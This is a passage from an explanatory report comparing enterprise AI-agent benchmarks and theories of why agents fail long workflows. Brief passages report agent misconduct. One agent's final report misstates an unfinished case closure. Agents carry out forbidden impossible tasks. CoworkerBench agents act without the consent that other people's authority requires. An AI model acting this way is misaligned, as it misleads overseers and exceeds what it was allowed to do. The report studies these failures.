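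The task has six checks. Three test whether the agent marked the right deal as won, sent a correct notice to the executive team, and sent the same details to the team that handles urgent support cases. The other three test that it did not notify any of three wrong teams. On Zapier's board, the agent passes only if it meets all six.

Under this rule, the best models did poorly at launch in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 9.9% of the private tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro 9.6% and GPT-5.4 7.6%. Opus and Gemini succeeded at mostly different tasks. Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus completed, and together they completed about 17% of the private tasks. Each model ran only once, so luck probably accounts for some of the difference, although Shepard and Salimans found that total scores typically varied by no more than about one point between runs.

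By early December, strict scores were far higher. Zapier lists the best result in each department:

| Department | Best strict score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 68.0% | Gemini 4 Neon |
| Operations | 68.0% | Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Finance | 65.0% | Gemini 4 Neon |
| Sales | 59.0% | Gemini 4 Neon |
| Support | 46.0% | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Human resources | 43.3% | GPT-6.2 Astra |

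No single model can have an overall score above about 58%, the share of tasks an agent would complete if it matched the best result in every department. Claude Fable 5.1, with help from a second model, has an overall score of 31.4% on the board, so the top strict result has at least tripled since April. Better models may not account for all of the increase, because Shepard and Salimans planned to keep correcting errors in the tasks, and the board now uses version 1.0.6.

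Artificial Analysis runs the same private set but scores it differently. Its *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) reports nearly 12,000 checks across the 657 tasks, or about 18 per task. Artificial Analysis sorts the checks into objectives, which the agent must achieve, and guardrails, which already hold at the start and must not be broken by the agent. The score is the share of objectives completed without breaking a guardrail.

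In the Meridian task, the three requirements would be objectives and the three prohibitions would be guardrails. An agent that missed the parent company's support case but did everything else correctly would meet two of the three objectives. It would fail the task on Zapier's leaderboard but earn two-thirds of the credit on Artificial Analysis's.

Under partial credit, the best score rose from 48.6% in July (Claude Fable 5) to 79.3% in November, when Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* ranked Gemini 4 Neon first. Deductions for guardrail violations still have a large effect on scores. Before these deductions, Gemini 4 Neon completed 94% of the objectives and Claude Fable 5 completed 73%.

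Scores from Zapier and Artificial Analysis should never be combined into a single series. A series running from Zapier's 9.9% in April to Artificial Analysis's 79.3% in November would overstate agents' progress, because Gemini 4 Neon can have completed at most 58% of the jobs under Zapier's strict rule.

Some entries also combine two models. Anthropic runs a safety filter on Claude Fable that refuses some requests, and the testers let an older Claude model handle those. In the July run of AutomationBench-AA, Opus 4.8 replaced Fable 5 on about 18% of the tasks. On Zapier's board, Opus 5 replaced Fable 5.1 on about 40%. Zapier leaves that entry out of its ranking by department because it isn't directly comparable, while Artificial Analysis ranked the combination of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 first. The leading entry on EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA uses the same fallback, so its 51.1% is not strictly one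 model's score either.

### A full working day in ORGWorld

A task in ORGWorld lasts nine simulated hours. The agent works with nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. It has routine duties and a project that involves several departments. The project has parts that only the agent's colleagues can complete, so the agent has to ask them for those parts and keep the project moving while new events change its priorities.

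Wong checks the business results, the timing and whether the agent did anything prohibited. A day counts as solved only if the agent met every responsibility and took no prohibited action. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 days (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 31 (55.4%). Of the 18 models, 13 solved fewer than 20% of the days.

With only 56 days, each day is worth 1.8 points, and the standard error of the leading score is about six points. The leader's eight-day lead over Gemini 4 Carbon is therefore suggestive but could be partly luck. Its lead over the 13 weakest models is much too large for luck to explain.

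*CoworkerBench* reports in its comparison of benchmarks that the simulated colleagues follow prewritten scripts. Scripts make it easier to give every agent the same conditions, but they probably also make the day more predictable than one in a real office, since a script can respond only to situations its author anticipated.

The best score for a whole day's work is higher than the best score on EnterpriseOps-Gym, where the reference solutions average about nine steps. This is not a controlled comparison, because Claude Fable 5.2, which achieved the whole-day score, is newer than the model that leads EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA. Still, the benchmark with the longest tasks may not be the hardest.

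### Why one best score is 33.5% and another 83.6%

EmailBench and CRM-Agent-Bench both test agents that call tools in simulated business software, yet their best scores are 50 points apart. CRM-Agent-Bench tested newer models, but its results suggest that this explains only a small part of the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same generation as EmailBench's leader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 76.0% of CRM-Agent-Bench tasks, less than eight points below the top score. Even GPT-4.1 Nano, an older and very small model, passed 64.3%.

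The scoring rules don't explain the gap either, since EmailBench has the more lenient one. Its low score is also close to what its leading model achieves on similar work elsewhere. In EnterpriseOps-Gym, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 51.3% of the email tasks and 34.6% of the calendar tasks, again with tool calls and under strict scoring. The high scores on CRM-Agent-Bench are the more unusual result. Three of its models also took part in the launch of AutomationBench, and their overall scores on CRM-Agent-Bench follow from the results that Banerjee and colleagues give for each domain:

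| Model | CRM-Agent-Bench | AutomationBench at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 9.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.0% | 1.5% |

The differences of about 70 points or more must come from the tasks and the agents' working conditions. Both benchmarks use tool calls and strict scoring, so neither the models nor the strictness of the grading can explain them.

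The tasks differ greatly in size. In CRM-Agent-Bench, the average number of tool calls per task ranged from about two to eight, depending on the model. On AutomationBench, the three leading models at launch averaged between 30 and 44. In CRM-Agent-Bench, 235 of the 555 contracts specify two or more required actions. The others specify one or none, although an agent may still have to look up information first.

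The builders also chose their tasks differently. Shepard and Salimans made AutomationBench tasks harder when models found them easy. Banerjee and colleagues took their tasks, including routine jobs, from five customer-record applications and a public collection of example workflows. They checked that every task was solvable but do not describe removing those that models could already do. Haiku's near-perfect result on AutomationBench's separate set of simple workflows is consistent with task choice contributing to the difference in scores.

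The customer support tasks in CRM-Agent-Bench are still hard. The 16 systems averaged a 56.4% success rate on them, compared with at least 77% in every other domain. Customer support makes up 125 of the 555 tasks, and a larger share would have lowered every model's total score.

Part of the difference may come from the help agents receive. The standard agent in CRM-Agent-Bench uses a routing system to send each turn of the conversation to a specialised part of the agent, which has its own instructions and a small set of tools. In AutomationBench, the agent has to search about 500 operations. Fewer tools alone would probably not close much of the gap, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gained less than five points when Shepard and Salimans supplied only the necessary ones. The specialised instructions could matter more, because they save the agent some of the work of deciding what to do, but Banerjee and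 colleagues did not report scores without them.

An agent in CRM-Agent-Bench can also ask the simulated customer for a missing detail or a correction, in a conversation of up to 30 turns. The agent in AutomationBench gets a single message and must find everything else in the records. In EmailBench, agents may see an outdated mailbox when they try to confirm a change.

Scores are also hard to compare because they depend on how much computing a model may use before it answers. When AutomationBench launched, GPT-5.4 scored 7.6% at a high reasoning setting and 1.2% with reasoning turned off. In EnterpriseOps-Gym, GPT-5.2 scored 31.8% at its high setting and 21.9% at its low one. When Malay and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120B's setting from low to high, its score in file storage rose from 8.6% to 41.0%. A table that lists models without their settings can therefore leave out a difference larger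 than the one between two competing models.

Ranking systems within a single benchmark avoids most of these problems, but the scores can still be too close for the ranking to be useful. The top eight systems in CRM-Agent-Bench are within three points of each other. Gemini 3.8 Flash came first in all three rounds that Banerjee and colleagues ran, averaging 85.5%, so its lead is unlikely to be pure luck. Below it, systems with similar scores changed places between rounds.

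A ranking on one benchmark also may not hold on another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about three points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on CRM-Agent-Bench, but Gemini completed nearly twice as many tasks as Claude on AutomationBench when that benchmark launched. A company choosing between the two models would learn more from the benchmark whose tasks, tools and rules most resemble its own than from the one with the higher scores.

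## The view that small errors multiply along a workflow

The simplest explanation for why agents do worse on whole jobs than on single steps is that a long job gives them more chances to go wrong. On this view, each step carries a small risk of an error that spoils the result and is not repaired later. These risks accumulate over the job, and agents are assumed to have no special difficulty with long work itself.

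Let p be the step accuracy, the probability that the agent does a single step correctly. If p is the same for every step and the outcome of one step does not affect the next, the agent gets all n steps right with probability:

success = pⁿ

At 95% accuracy per step, an agent completes only about 36% of 20-step jobs. At 99%, it completes about 82%.

The formula also gives the agent's horizon H, here the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level s. Setting pᴴ equal to s and taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln p = ln s, and therefore:

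H = ln s / ln p

| Step accuracy | Success over 10 steps | Over 20 steps | Over 100 steps | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 steps | 4 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 693 steps | 223 steps |

When errors are rare, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% cuts the error rate to a tenth, which lengthens the 50% horizon from about 69 steps to about 693.

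The view is attractive because one number, the error rate per step, can explain why agents that look competent at every step still fail under strict scoring. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) apply it directly to agents, arguing that even a small error rate per step can turn reliable work on short tasks into near-certain failure on long ones.

### Small gains per step, large gains in length

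This arithmetic can seem discouraging. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 slide deck that includes a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. If small errors shorten the horizon so much, small improvements must lengthen it just as much.

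If a model's 50% horizon doubles with every new version, going from one step to two requires step accuracy to rise from 50% to 71%, but going from 64 steps to 128 requires a rise from only 98.9% to 99.5%. Tests on single steps would show progress almost stopping, even while the length of job the versions can complete keeps doubling. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests therefore understate the economic value of better models, since employers often pay for labour by time.

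The same sensitivity makes the formula hard to use for forecasting. Over 100 steps, a step accuracy of 98.9% gives a success rate of about 33%, and 99.5% gives about 61%. A tester would have to know an agent's step accuracy to within a fraction of a percentage point to predict whether it will usually succeed.

### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, measured task length in minutes instead of steps. He used data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. METR defines a task's length as the time a human needs for it, however long the agent takes. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR found that this horizon had doubled about every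 seven months since 2019.

Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, calls this chance the hazard rate. A constant hazard gives each agent a half-life, like a radioactive isotope:

success = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

Here t is the length of the task and T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The formula also predicts that the 80% time horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

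The prediction was roughly right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data. Its 50% horizon of 59 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15. Across models, however, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons about five times shorter than 50% horizons, while the prediction is about three times. The comparison is also weaker evidence because, as METR (2026) notes, both horizons come from one curve with two parameters and are not fully independent estimates.

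Ord fitted exponential curves to the results of six agents and judged, without a formal comparison, that they matched about as well as METR's own curves, with one parameter fewer. He took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks, all of them essential, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. Humans did better than a constant hazard rate would predict. They succeeded at about half of 90-minute tasks, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate there was above 20%.

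### More steps or harder ones

Jacob Hilton replied to Ord in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* that a longer task has more subtasks and is also more likely to include a very hard one. In his model, success depends only on the hardest subtask. The task draws as many random numbers as it has subtasks, the agent draws a number of its own that reflects its ability, and the agent succeeds if the largest number of all is one of its own. Every number has the same chance of being the largest, so the agent's chance of success is its share of the draws. If the number of subtasks is proportional to the task's length, this gives:

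success = 1 / (1 + t / T₅₀)

Hilton's model predicts how steeply success should fall with task length, and the measured slopes for 14 language models were between 0.71 and 1.13 times the prediction. If Ord is right, making an agent slightly more reliable at everything would let it complete longer jobs, whereas if Hilton is right, the agent has to get better at the hardest parts, and extra care on routine steps would achieve little. Hilton accepts that both models are incomplete, since Ord's leaves out recovery from small errors and his own leaves out failures on easier subtasks. Ord answered that he regarded his constant-hazard model as a null hypothesis and expected a better model to replace it.

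Hamilton (2026) soon offered one. He refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rise or fall:

success = exp(−(t / λ)ᵏ)

The parameter λ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, as in Ord's model, and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. This persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

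The three formulas differ most on tasks much shorter or much longer than the 50% horizon:

| Task length relative to the 50% time horizon | Constant hazard | Hilton's model | Weibull with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 99.3% | 99.0% | 95.7% |
| One tenth | 93% | 91% | 84% |
| Twice | 25% | 33% | 35% |
| Eight times | 0.4% | 11% | 9% |

None of the newer curves clearly fits the data best. Hamilton's Weibull curve fitted seven language models better, and METR's logistic curve, which has the same form as Hilton's but with an adjustable slope, fitted the other seven better. METR (2026) later tested a wider range of curves on tasks left out of the fitting, and the Weibull and most of the logistic versions did about equally well. Ord concludes that 99% horizons, which matter for much useful work, are deeply uncertain.

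METR also found that models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and that these failures distort the fitted curve. When METR changed the data to count Claude Opus 4.6 as passing every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Accumulated errors are unlikely to cause failures on such short tasks, so even in METR's suite some failures probably have another cause.

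A good fit would not show what happens inside a task either. Suppose an agent has an error rate of 1% per step on half of all tasks and 10% on the other half, and the rate never changes within a task. It would complete about 63% of the 10-step tasks and 47% of the 20-step tasks. If all tasks were alike, 63% over 10 steps would imply just under 40% over 20. The actual figure is higher because the long tasks the agent completes are mostly the easy ones, but it could be mistaken for a sign that the agent makes fewer errors as it goes on.

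Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the hazard can appear to fall across a collection of tasks even when it is constant or rising within each one. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. His first model may therefore still be right about individual tasks, although it fails for the whole collection. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict agents' reliability on such tasks.

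### What the formula assumes

The step version of the model makes several assumptions, and the result shifts in different directions depending on which one fails. In the table, p is the average step accuracy, except in the third row, where it comes from short tasks.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Actual success compared with pⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| All steps in a job are equally hard | One step is much harder than the rest | Lower |
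| All jobs are equally hard | Some jobs are easy and others hard | Higher |
| Accuracy does not depend on the job's length | The same step is harder in a longer job | Lower |
| Errors are independent | Errors cluster in a few runs | Higher |
| Agents never recover | Agents notice and repair some errors | Higher |
| Every step is necessary | Some errors do not affect the result | Higher |

If a 20-step job has 19 trivial steps and one that the agent gets right half the time, the average step accuracy is 97.5%. The formula gives a success rate of 60%, but the true rate is 50%. Clustered errors can have a much larger effect. An agent that gets every step right in 95% of its runs and every step wrong in the other 5% has a step accuracy of 95%. It completes 95% of its 20-step jobs, but the formula gives 36%.

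Zhao tested whether a step is equally hard in short and long tasks. At each step, a model had to multiply a number by one listed coefficient and add another. Each 48-step task began with the same 24 steps as a shorter task. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. In the same comparison with 48 and 96 steps, a second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a success rate on the shared steps that was 31.5 percentage points lower in the longer task.

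Longer lists of coefficients were the largest cause of the higher error rate on long tasks in both models, although they added only 144 tokens (word fragments) to Qwen3-8B's prompt. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a long task as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. Step accuracy measured on short tasks would therefore have overstated success on long ones. These were arithmetic exercises without tools, so the size of the effect in office work is unknown.

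*LEAD* (2026) likewise reports that models can carry out a long task stably only if it is divided into parts, even when the prompt includes the solution strategy. Completely separating the parts would make errors harder to correct, so the paper's method keeps some of the surrounding context and checks a few steps ahead.

Recovery can change the prediction just as much. *When to Intervene?* (2026) studied agents that had already recovered from one error. They recovered unaided from 56.8% of later errors, and from 76.0% of those that were the same type as the earlier one. If an agent with 95% step accuracy repaired 56.8% of all its errors, its rate of lasting errors would drop from 5% to about 2.2% per step, and its success over 20 steps would rise from 36% to about 65%. The recovery rate may be lower in business software, where an agent cannot take back an email it has sent to the wrong customer.

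Agents can also do a step several times and take the majority answer. With three independent attempts at 95% accuracy, the majority is wrong only about 0.7% of the time, which would raise success over 20 steps to about 86%. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) used repeated attempts on each basic operation to carry a calculation reliably through 196 dependent tool calls. But voting cannot remove a mistake the model makes in most of its attempts, and Sinha and colleagues found that it helped only slightly on their task.

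Wang and colleagues define n as the minimum number of actions an ideal agent would need, since an agent that takes 50 actions because it keeps failing at one simple subtask has not attempted a 50-step job. Testing the model on enterprise tasks requires a practical estimate of this number, such as the length of a reference solution.

### When earlier mistakes cause later ones

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether step accuracy stays constant during a run. They wanted to separate carrying out a plan from making one, so they gave the model both the plan and the knowledge it needed. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, which counts as one step, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

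Almost all the models Sinha and colleagues tested, from the open Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, were near-perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had been constant, it would have been about 95.5% or less per turn, well below what the model achieved on the first. Accuracy on individual turns declined during the run. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so one old error could not make every later turn count as a mistake.

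The decline could come from the conversation's growing length or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. They call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model is more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones. They suggest this happens because models learn in training to continue a text in the most likely way, which after many errors is to make another.

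The effect also appeared in larger models. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but got worse as the share of errors in it increased.

Self-conditioning can't explain an agent's first mistake, however. If that mistake fails the task and can't be repaired, lower accuracy afterwards doesn't affect the success rate. Self-conditioning matters when recovery is possible, because it makes the agent less accurate when it has a mistake to fix. It also lowers the average step accuracy if steps after the first mistake are included, so pⁿ will predict fewer successes than the agent achieves.

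Reasoning models, which write out intermediate thoughts before they answer, did much better. Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on were equally accurate at turn 100 no matter how many of their earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Asking models to check their previous total gave mixed results, partly because the checks filled the context window and introduced new errors. Removing older turns from the context helped, but this is safe only when the agent no longer needs them.

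Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could do no more than six at 80% accuracy. Among 2025's reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro could do 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the horizon formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 additions. Sinha and colleagues caution that a model could in principle add a list of numbers in parallel, so a long sum is not quite the same as a long chain of dependent steps.

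Later work suggests that reasoning only partly solves the problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems with one or two incorrect draft solutions, and told them to verify each draft before solving the problem themselves. On ten hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong draft reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 55.6% to 30.6% and GPT-OSS-20B's from 51.9% to 17.5%. GPT-5's accuracy barely changed, from 88.8% to 88.1%, but it fell almost six points on problems from the 2025 competition. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect.

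The two experiments are compatible because a wrong draft is an attempt at the same problem the model has to solve, while the errors in the running-sum task belong to earlier turns. An agent that retries a failed step with the failed attempt still in its context is closer to the situation that Cheng and colleagues tested. Their results suggest that the effect would be much smaller in the strongest models than in small open ones.

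Evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They judged that something like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of failures from GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% from WebShop, a simulated shop, and 48% from ALFWorld, which simulates households. But an agent may also repeat a mistake because it never understood the task, and a reader can't reliably tell the two causes apart from a transcript.

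*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows that different parts of the same job can fail in different ways. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, kept a ledger for 400 steps, numbering each record, adding two figures and recognising records it had seen before. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps, and its additions stayed roughly as accurate as at the start. But its error rate in recognising duplicates rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Part of the rise came from harder steps, since only the later part of the ledger could contain repeats from 150 or 300 steps earlier. The model did not miss repeats of more recent records any more often in the second half.

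Serval then raised the record number in one of the model's own answers by ten. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message included the last correct number, the model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20 runs. These reminders came from a program that had the correct answers. An agent in business software can often get the correct value by looking up the current record again, as long as it does so before acting on the wrong one.

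## The view that agents lack a plan and miss the rules

Another explanation is that agents often do not work out which steps a job requires. The formula for multiplied errors assumes the steps are known and accounts only for how often an agent gets each one right. A business request usually names a result, and the agent has to search the company's records and rules for the actions that will produce it. If it overlooks one, it can carry out all the others perfectly and still fail.

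Malay and colleagues describe one such example from the human resources department in EnterpriseOps-Gym. An administrator tells the agent that James Hill's problem with his portal account is over, and asks it to wrap up his case and add a follow-up survey using the case's first task. No rule defines "wrap up", but the policy forbids closing a case with active mandatory tasks, and Hill's case has two active tasks and a pending approval. The agent therefore has to deactivate both tasks, record the approval and close the case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the right employee, case, tasks and survey, and set up the survey correctly. It then relabelled the first task as a survey instead of deactivating it, and never closed the case. In its final report, it told the administrator that Hill could complete the survey as part of the wrap-up.

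The formula counts a missing step as a wrong step, so both explanations can fit the same success rate, but they differ in where errors should occur. If the planning view is right, errors cluster at steps that the request does not mention, and telling an agent about those steps should raise its success sharply without any change to the model.

### Giving agents a plan

Malay and colleagues tested this view in the three hardest departments by giving each agent the request and a plan that their task authors had written. For comparison, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write plans from the same request and policy. Without a plan, the agent decides what to do as it goes along.

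| Department | Model | No plan | Plan by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Plan by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7% | 27.4% | 55.7% |
| Customer service | Kimi K2 | 7.1% | 19.6% | 42.2% |
| Customer service | Qwen3-30B | 5.4% | 15.2% | 33.9% |
| Customer service | Qwen3-4B | 3.8% | 16.8% | 37.2% |
| IT service management | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.6% | 22.2% | 33.3% |
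| IT service management | Kimi K2 | 12.2% | 18.1% | 29.1% |
| IT service management | Qwen3-30B | 6.7% | 11.7% | 20.9% |
| IT service management | Qwen3-4B | 5.6% | 12.2% | 23.3% |
| Human resources | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.6% | 30.4% | 56.5% |
| Human resources | Kimi K2 | 8.2% | 17.2% | 34.5% |
| Human resources | Qwen3-30B | 7.6% | 17.9% | 33.2% |
| Human resources | Qwen3-4B | 7.1% | 19.6% | 36.4% |

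Human plans raised the success rates of the three weaker models by 14 to 35 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by up to 39. Qwen3-4B, a very small model, completed 3.8% of the customer-service tasks on its own and 37.2% with a human plan, slightly more than the best unaided model, GPT-5, at 36.4%. It could evidently carry out many tasks that it could not plan itself. Malay and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is planning, not tool use.

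The same table shows that execution still matters. Given the same human plans, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat Qwen3-4B by 10 to 20 points in every department. Yet even with a correct plan, Sonnet failed 44% of the customer-service tasks and two-thirds of the IT tasks. Those failures need an explanation other than a missing plan, such as mistakes in carrying out the plan, departures from it, or faulty checks.

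When Sonnet followed a model-written plan, the planner was also Sonnet and had the same information. Planning first raised its success by 5 to 11 points, about a quarter of what the human plan added in each department. So a lack of ability does not explain the whole deficit. Sonnet could work out more of the required steps than it did when it planned as it went along, although the extra computing may also have helped.

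### What a plan gives away

A human plan gives the agent information as well as steps, because its author had already completed the job in the simulated company and knew where the traps were. In one IT task, two incidents at different companies have the number INC0000004. The lookup tool returns the wrong one first, with a different description, status and assignee from those in the request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it without comparing these details with the request. A plan that told the agent to find the resolved incident would have given it a fact it was supposed to discover.

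Plans can also clarify ambiguous rules. In the support case with the customer's missing email address, a plan could include both a step, looking up the contact, and an interpretation of a debatable rule, labeling the article "suggested". The task's author wrote both the plan and the checks, so the plan follows the interpretation that the checks enforce. Where a policy is ambiguous, some of the gain from a human plan therefore comes from clarifying the task, which supports the third explanation, that faulty tasks exaggerate the failure.

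The experiment also leaves out the work of finding the right rule in a company's files, because every agent received the relevant policy.

*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) helps separate the effect of knowing the rules from the effect of having a plan. Its system uses a conventional search program to order tool calls, based on rules about what each tool requires and changes. On one category of tasks, an ordinary agent scored higher when its prompt included the same rules as notes, even without a plan. The rules alone did not account for all of the planning system's advantage, so knowing them and ordering the steps both seem to contribute.

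Another possibility is that any extra text about the task makes an agent more careful. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) controls for this with a sham plan, made of shuffled words from the policy and as long as the real plan. If the real plan did better than the sham, its content would have to be the reason, but the comparison would not show whether the order of the steps or the facts in them helped.

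Plans that only set priorities appear to do little to improve success. *The Default Trap* (2026) gave agents in simulated shops and airlines plans that changed which information they looked up first. For one model in the shop, the plan shifted that first choice by 93 percentage points, yet success was 80.0% without a plan, 77.8% with one plan and 75.6% with another. Across the main evaluation of 1,080 runs, the effect on success ranged from −6.7 to +5.1 percentage points, and none of the differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. This is compatible with the result from EnterpriseOps-Gym, whose plans covered the whole job and tied each action to the policy.

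The clearest evidence against this view comes from agents that operate websites. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave three small models plans based on expert annotations for 104 tasks on live sites. The best model, GPT-5 nano, completed only 36.4% of the tasks. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page, and it often repeated actions that had already failed. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that execution is the main bottleneck.

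The two studies separate planning from execution differently. A plan in the web study has about three subgoals, such as finding the nearest store, and the agent must work out the clicks itself. A plan in EnterpriseOps-Gym justifies each action, so the agent only has to make the corresponding tool call. A more detailed plan removes more of the remaining difficulty, so a large gain from one is weaker evidence of poor strategy than it first appears.

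Plans written in advance can also be wrong. When Aghzal and colleagues let agents revise a plan once after exploring the site, success rose substantially, although the revised plans resembled the human ones less. *AgentWorld* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents, likewise found that a plan's value depended on whether agents could change it during the work.

### Subagents and extra tools

Success fell when Malay and colleagues divided the work among subagents, which might have helped if the jobs were too much for one agent to plan. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a plan, split it into subtasks and give each to a separate subagent. Compared with using the plan alone, success fell from 27.4% to 16.2% in customer service, from 30.4% to 18.5% in human resources and from 22.2% to 20.0% in IT. The human resources score was also below the score with no plan, and the customer service score was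 slightly below it.

Malay and colleagues attribute the loss to dependencies between steps. One customer-service job requires the agent to create a support group, add an employee to it and assign a case to both. If a different subagent handles each step, each later one needs the identifiers that the previous one obtained. Dividing the work is more successful when tasks require several roles, as in AgentWorld, where teams solved 52.0% of tasks and a single agent that took on every role solved 28.6%.

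Malay and colleagues also tested whether agents fail because they choose the wrong tools. They asked Claude to pick tools that looked relevant to each task but weren't needed, and added 5, 10 or 15 of them to the list. Claude Sonnet 4.5's completion rate rose by 0.07, 2.35 and 0.64 points respectively, differences small enough to be due to chance. Its output grew by 4 to 9%.

The result also suggests that Sonnet did not depend heavily on hints in the benchmark's short tool list, because if it had, adding misleading tools should have lowered its score. But the experiment added only fifteen tools, far fewer than a large company's software offers, so it does not show that choosing tools is easy in general.

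### Rules and impossible tasks

Malay and colleagues used a model to sort EnterpriseOps-Gym's checks by whether they tested the main objective, the consistency of the records, or compliance with policy. In IT service management, agents passed 53.7% of the objective checks but only 30.0% of the policy checks. The respective figures were 58.3% and 45.5% in customer service, and 63.2% and 50.4% in human resources. In email and calendar tasks, agents did slightly better on policy than on the objective, but these results come from only 12 and 19 samples. Rules do not seem to be difficult everywhere, and agents have the most trouble with them in the departments where the benchmark has most of its policy checks.

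The 30 impossible tasks test whether an agent notices that a rule or missing resource blocks the whole job. Each combines three or four constraints on average, with about ten checks for side effects. GPT-5.2 at its low reasoning setting did best, declining cleanly in 53.9% of cases, followed by DeepSeek V3.2 at 53.8%. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model overall, scored 50.0%, and the weakest models about 30%.

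With so few tasks, the standard error is roughly nine points, so the order of the leading models means little. A high score also doesn't necessarily show that an agent recognised the obstacle, because an agent that gives up easily leaves few side effects and may pass for that reason. GPT-5.2 declined slightly less often at its high setting than at its low one, although it completed far more of the benchmark overall. A fuller test would also count how often agents decline tasks they could have completed. Still, even the best agent failed to stop cleanly in nearly half of the cases, and carrying out a forbidden task more accurately would only make the result worse.

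### What is not the agent's to decide

Many of the rules in CoworkerBench concern other people's authority. Barres and colleagues classify each of its 566 checks by what makes it difficult. A check is technical if the agent can pass it alone with what it received, and organisational if the agent's relationship to other people determines what it must do. At the television station, updating the listings is technically easy, but the advertiser's new slot requires the sales manager's agreement.

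On average, agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 69.7% of the organisational ones. They passed 61.3% of the organisational checks on discretion and fairness, such as keeping a colleague's confidence. All 20 combinations of model and reasoning setting did worse on organisational checks than on technical ones. When the strongest agents failed a task with both kinds of check, they had passed every technical check in 79% of cases.

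These percentages partly reflect the benchmark's design. Barres and colleagues deliberately kept the technical work easy and made the organisational side difficult, so the 92.8% does not mean that agents have nearly mastered technical office work. The comparison shows that agents can do a job's ordinary tasks and still fail because they do something without getting the consent it requires from another person.

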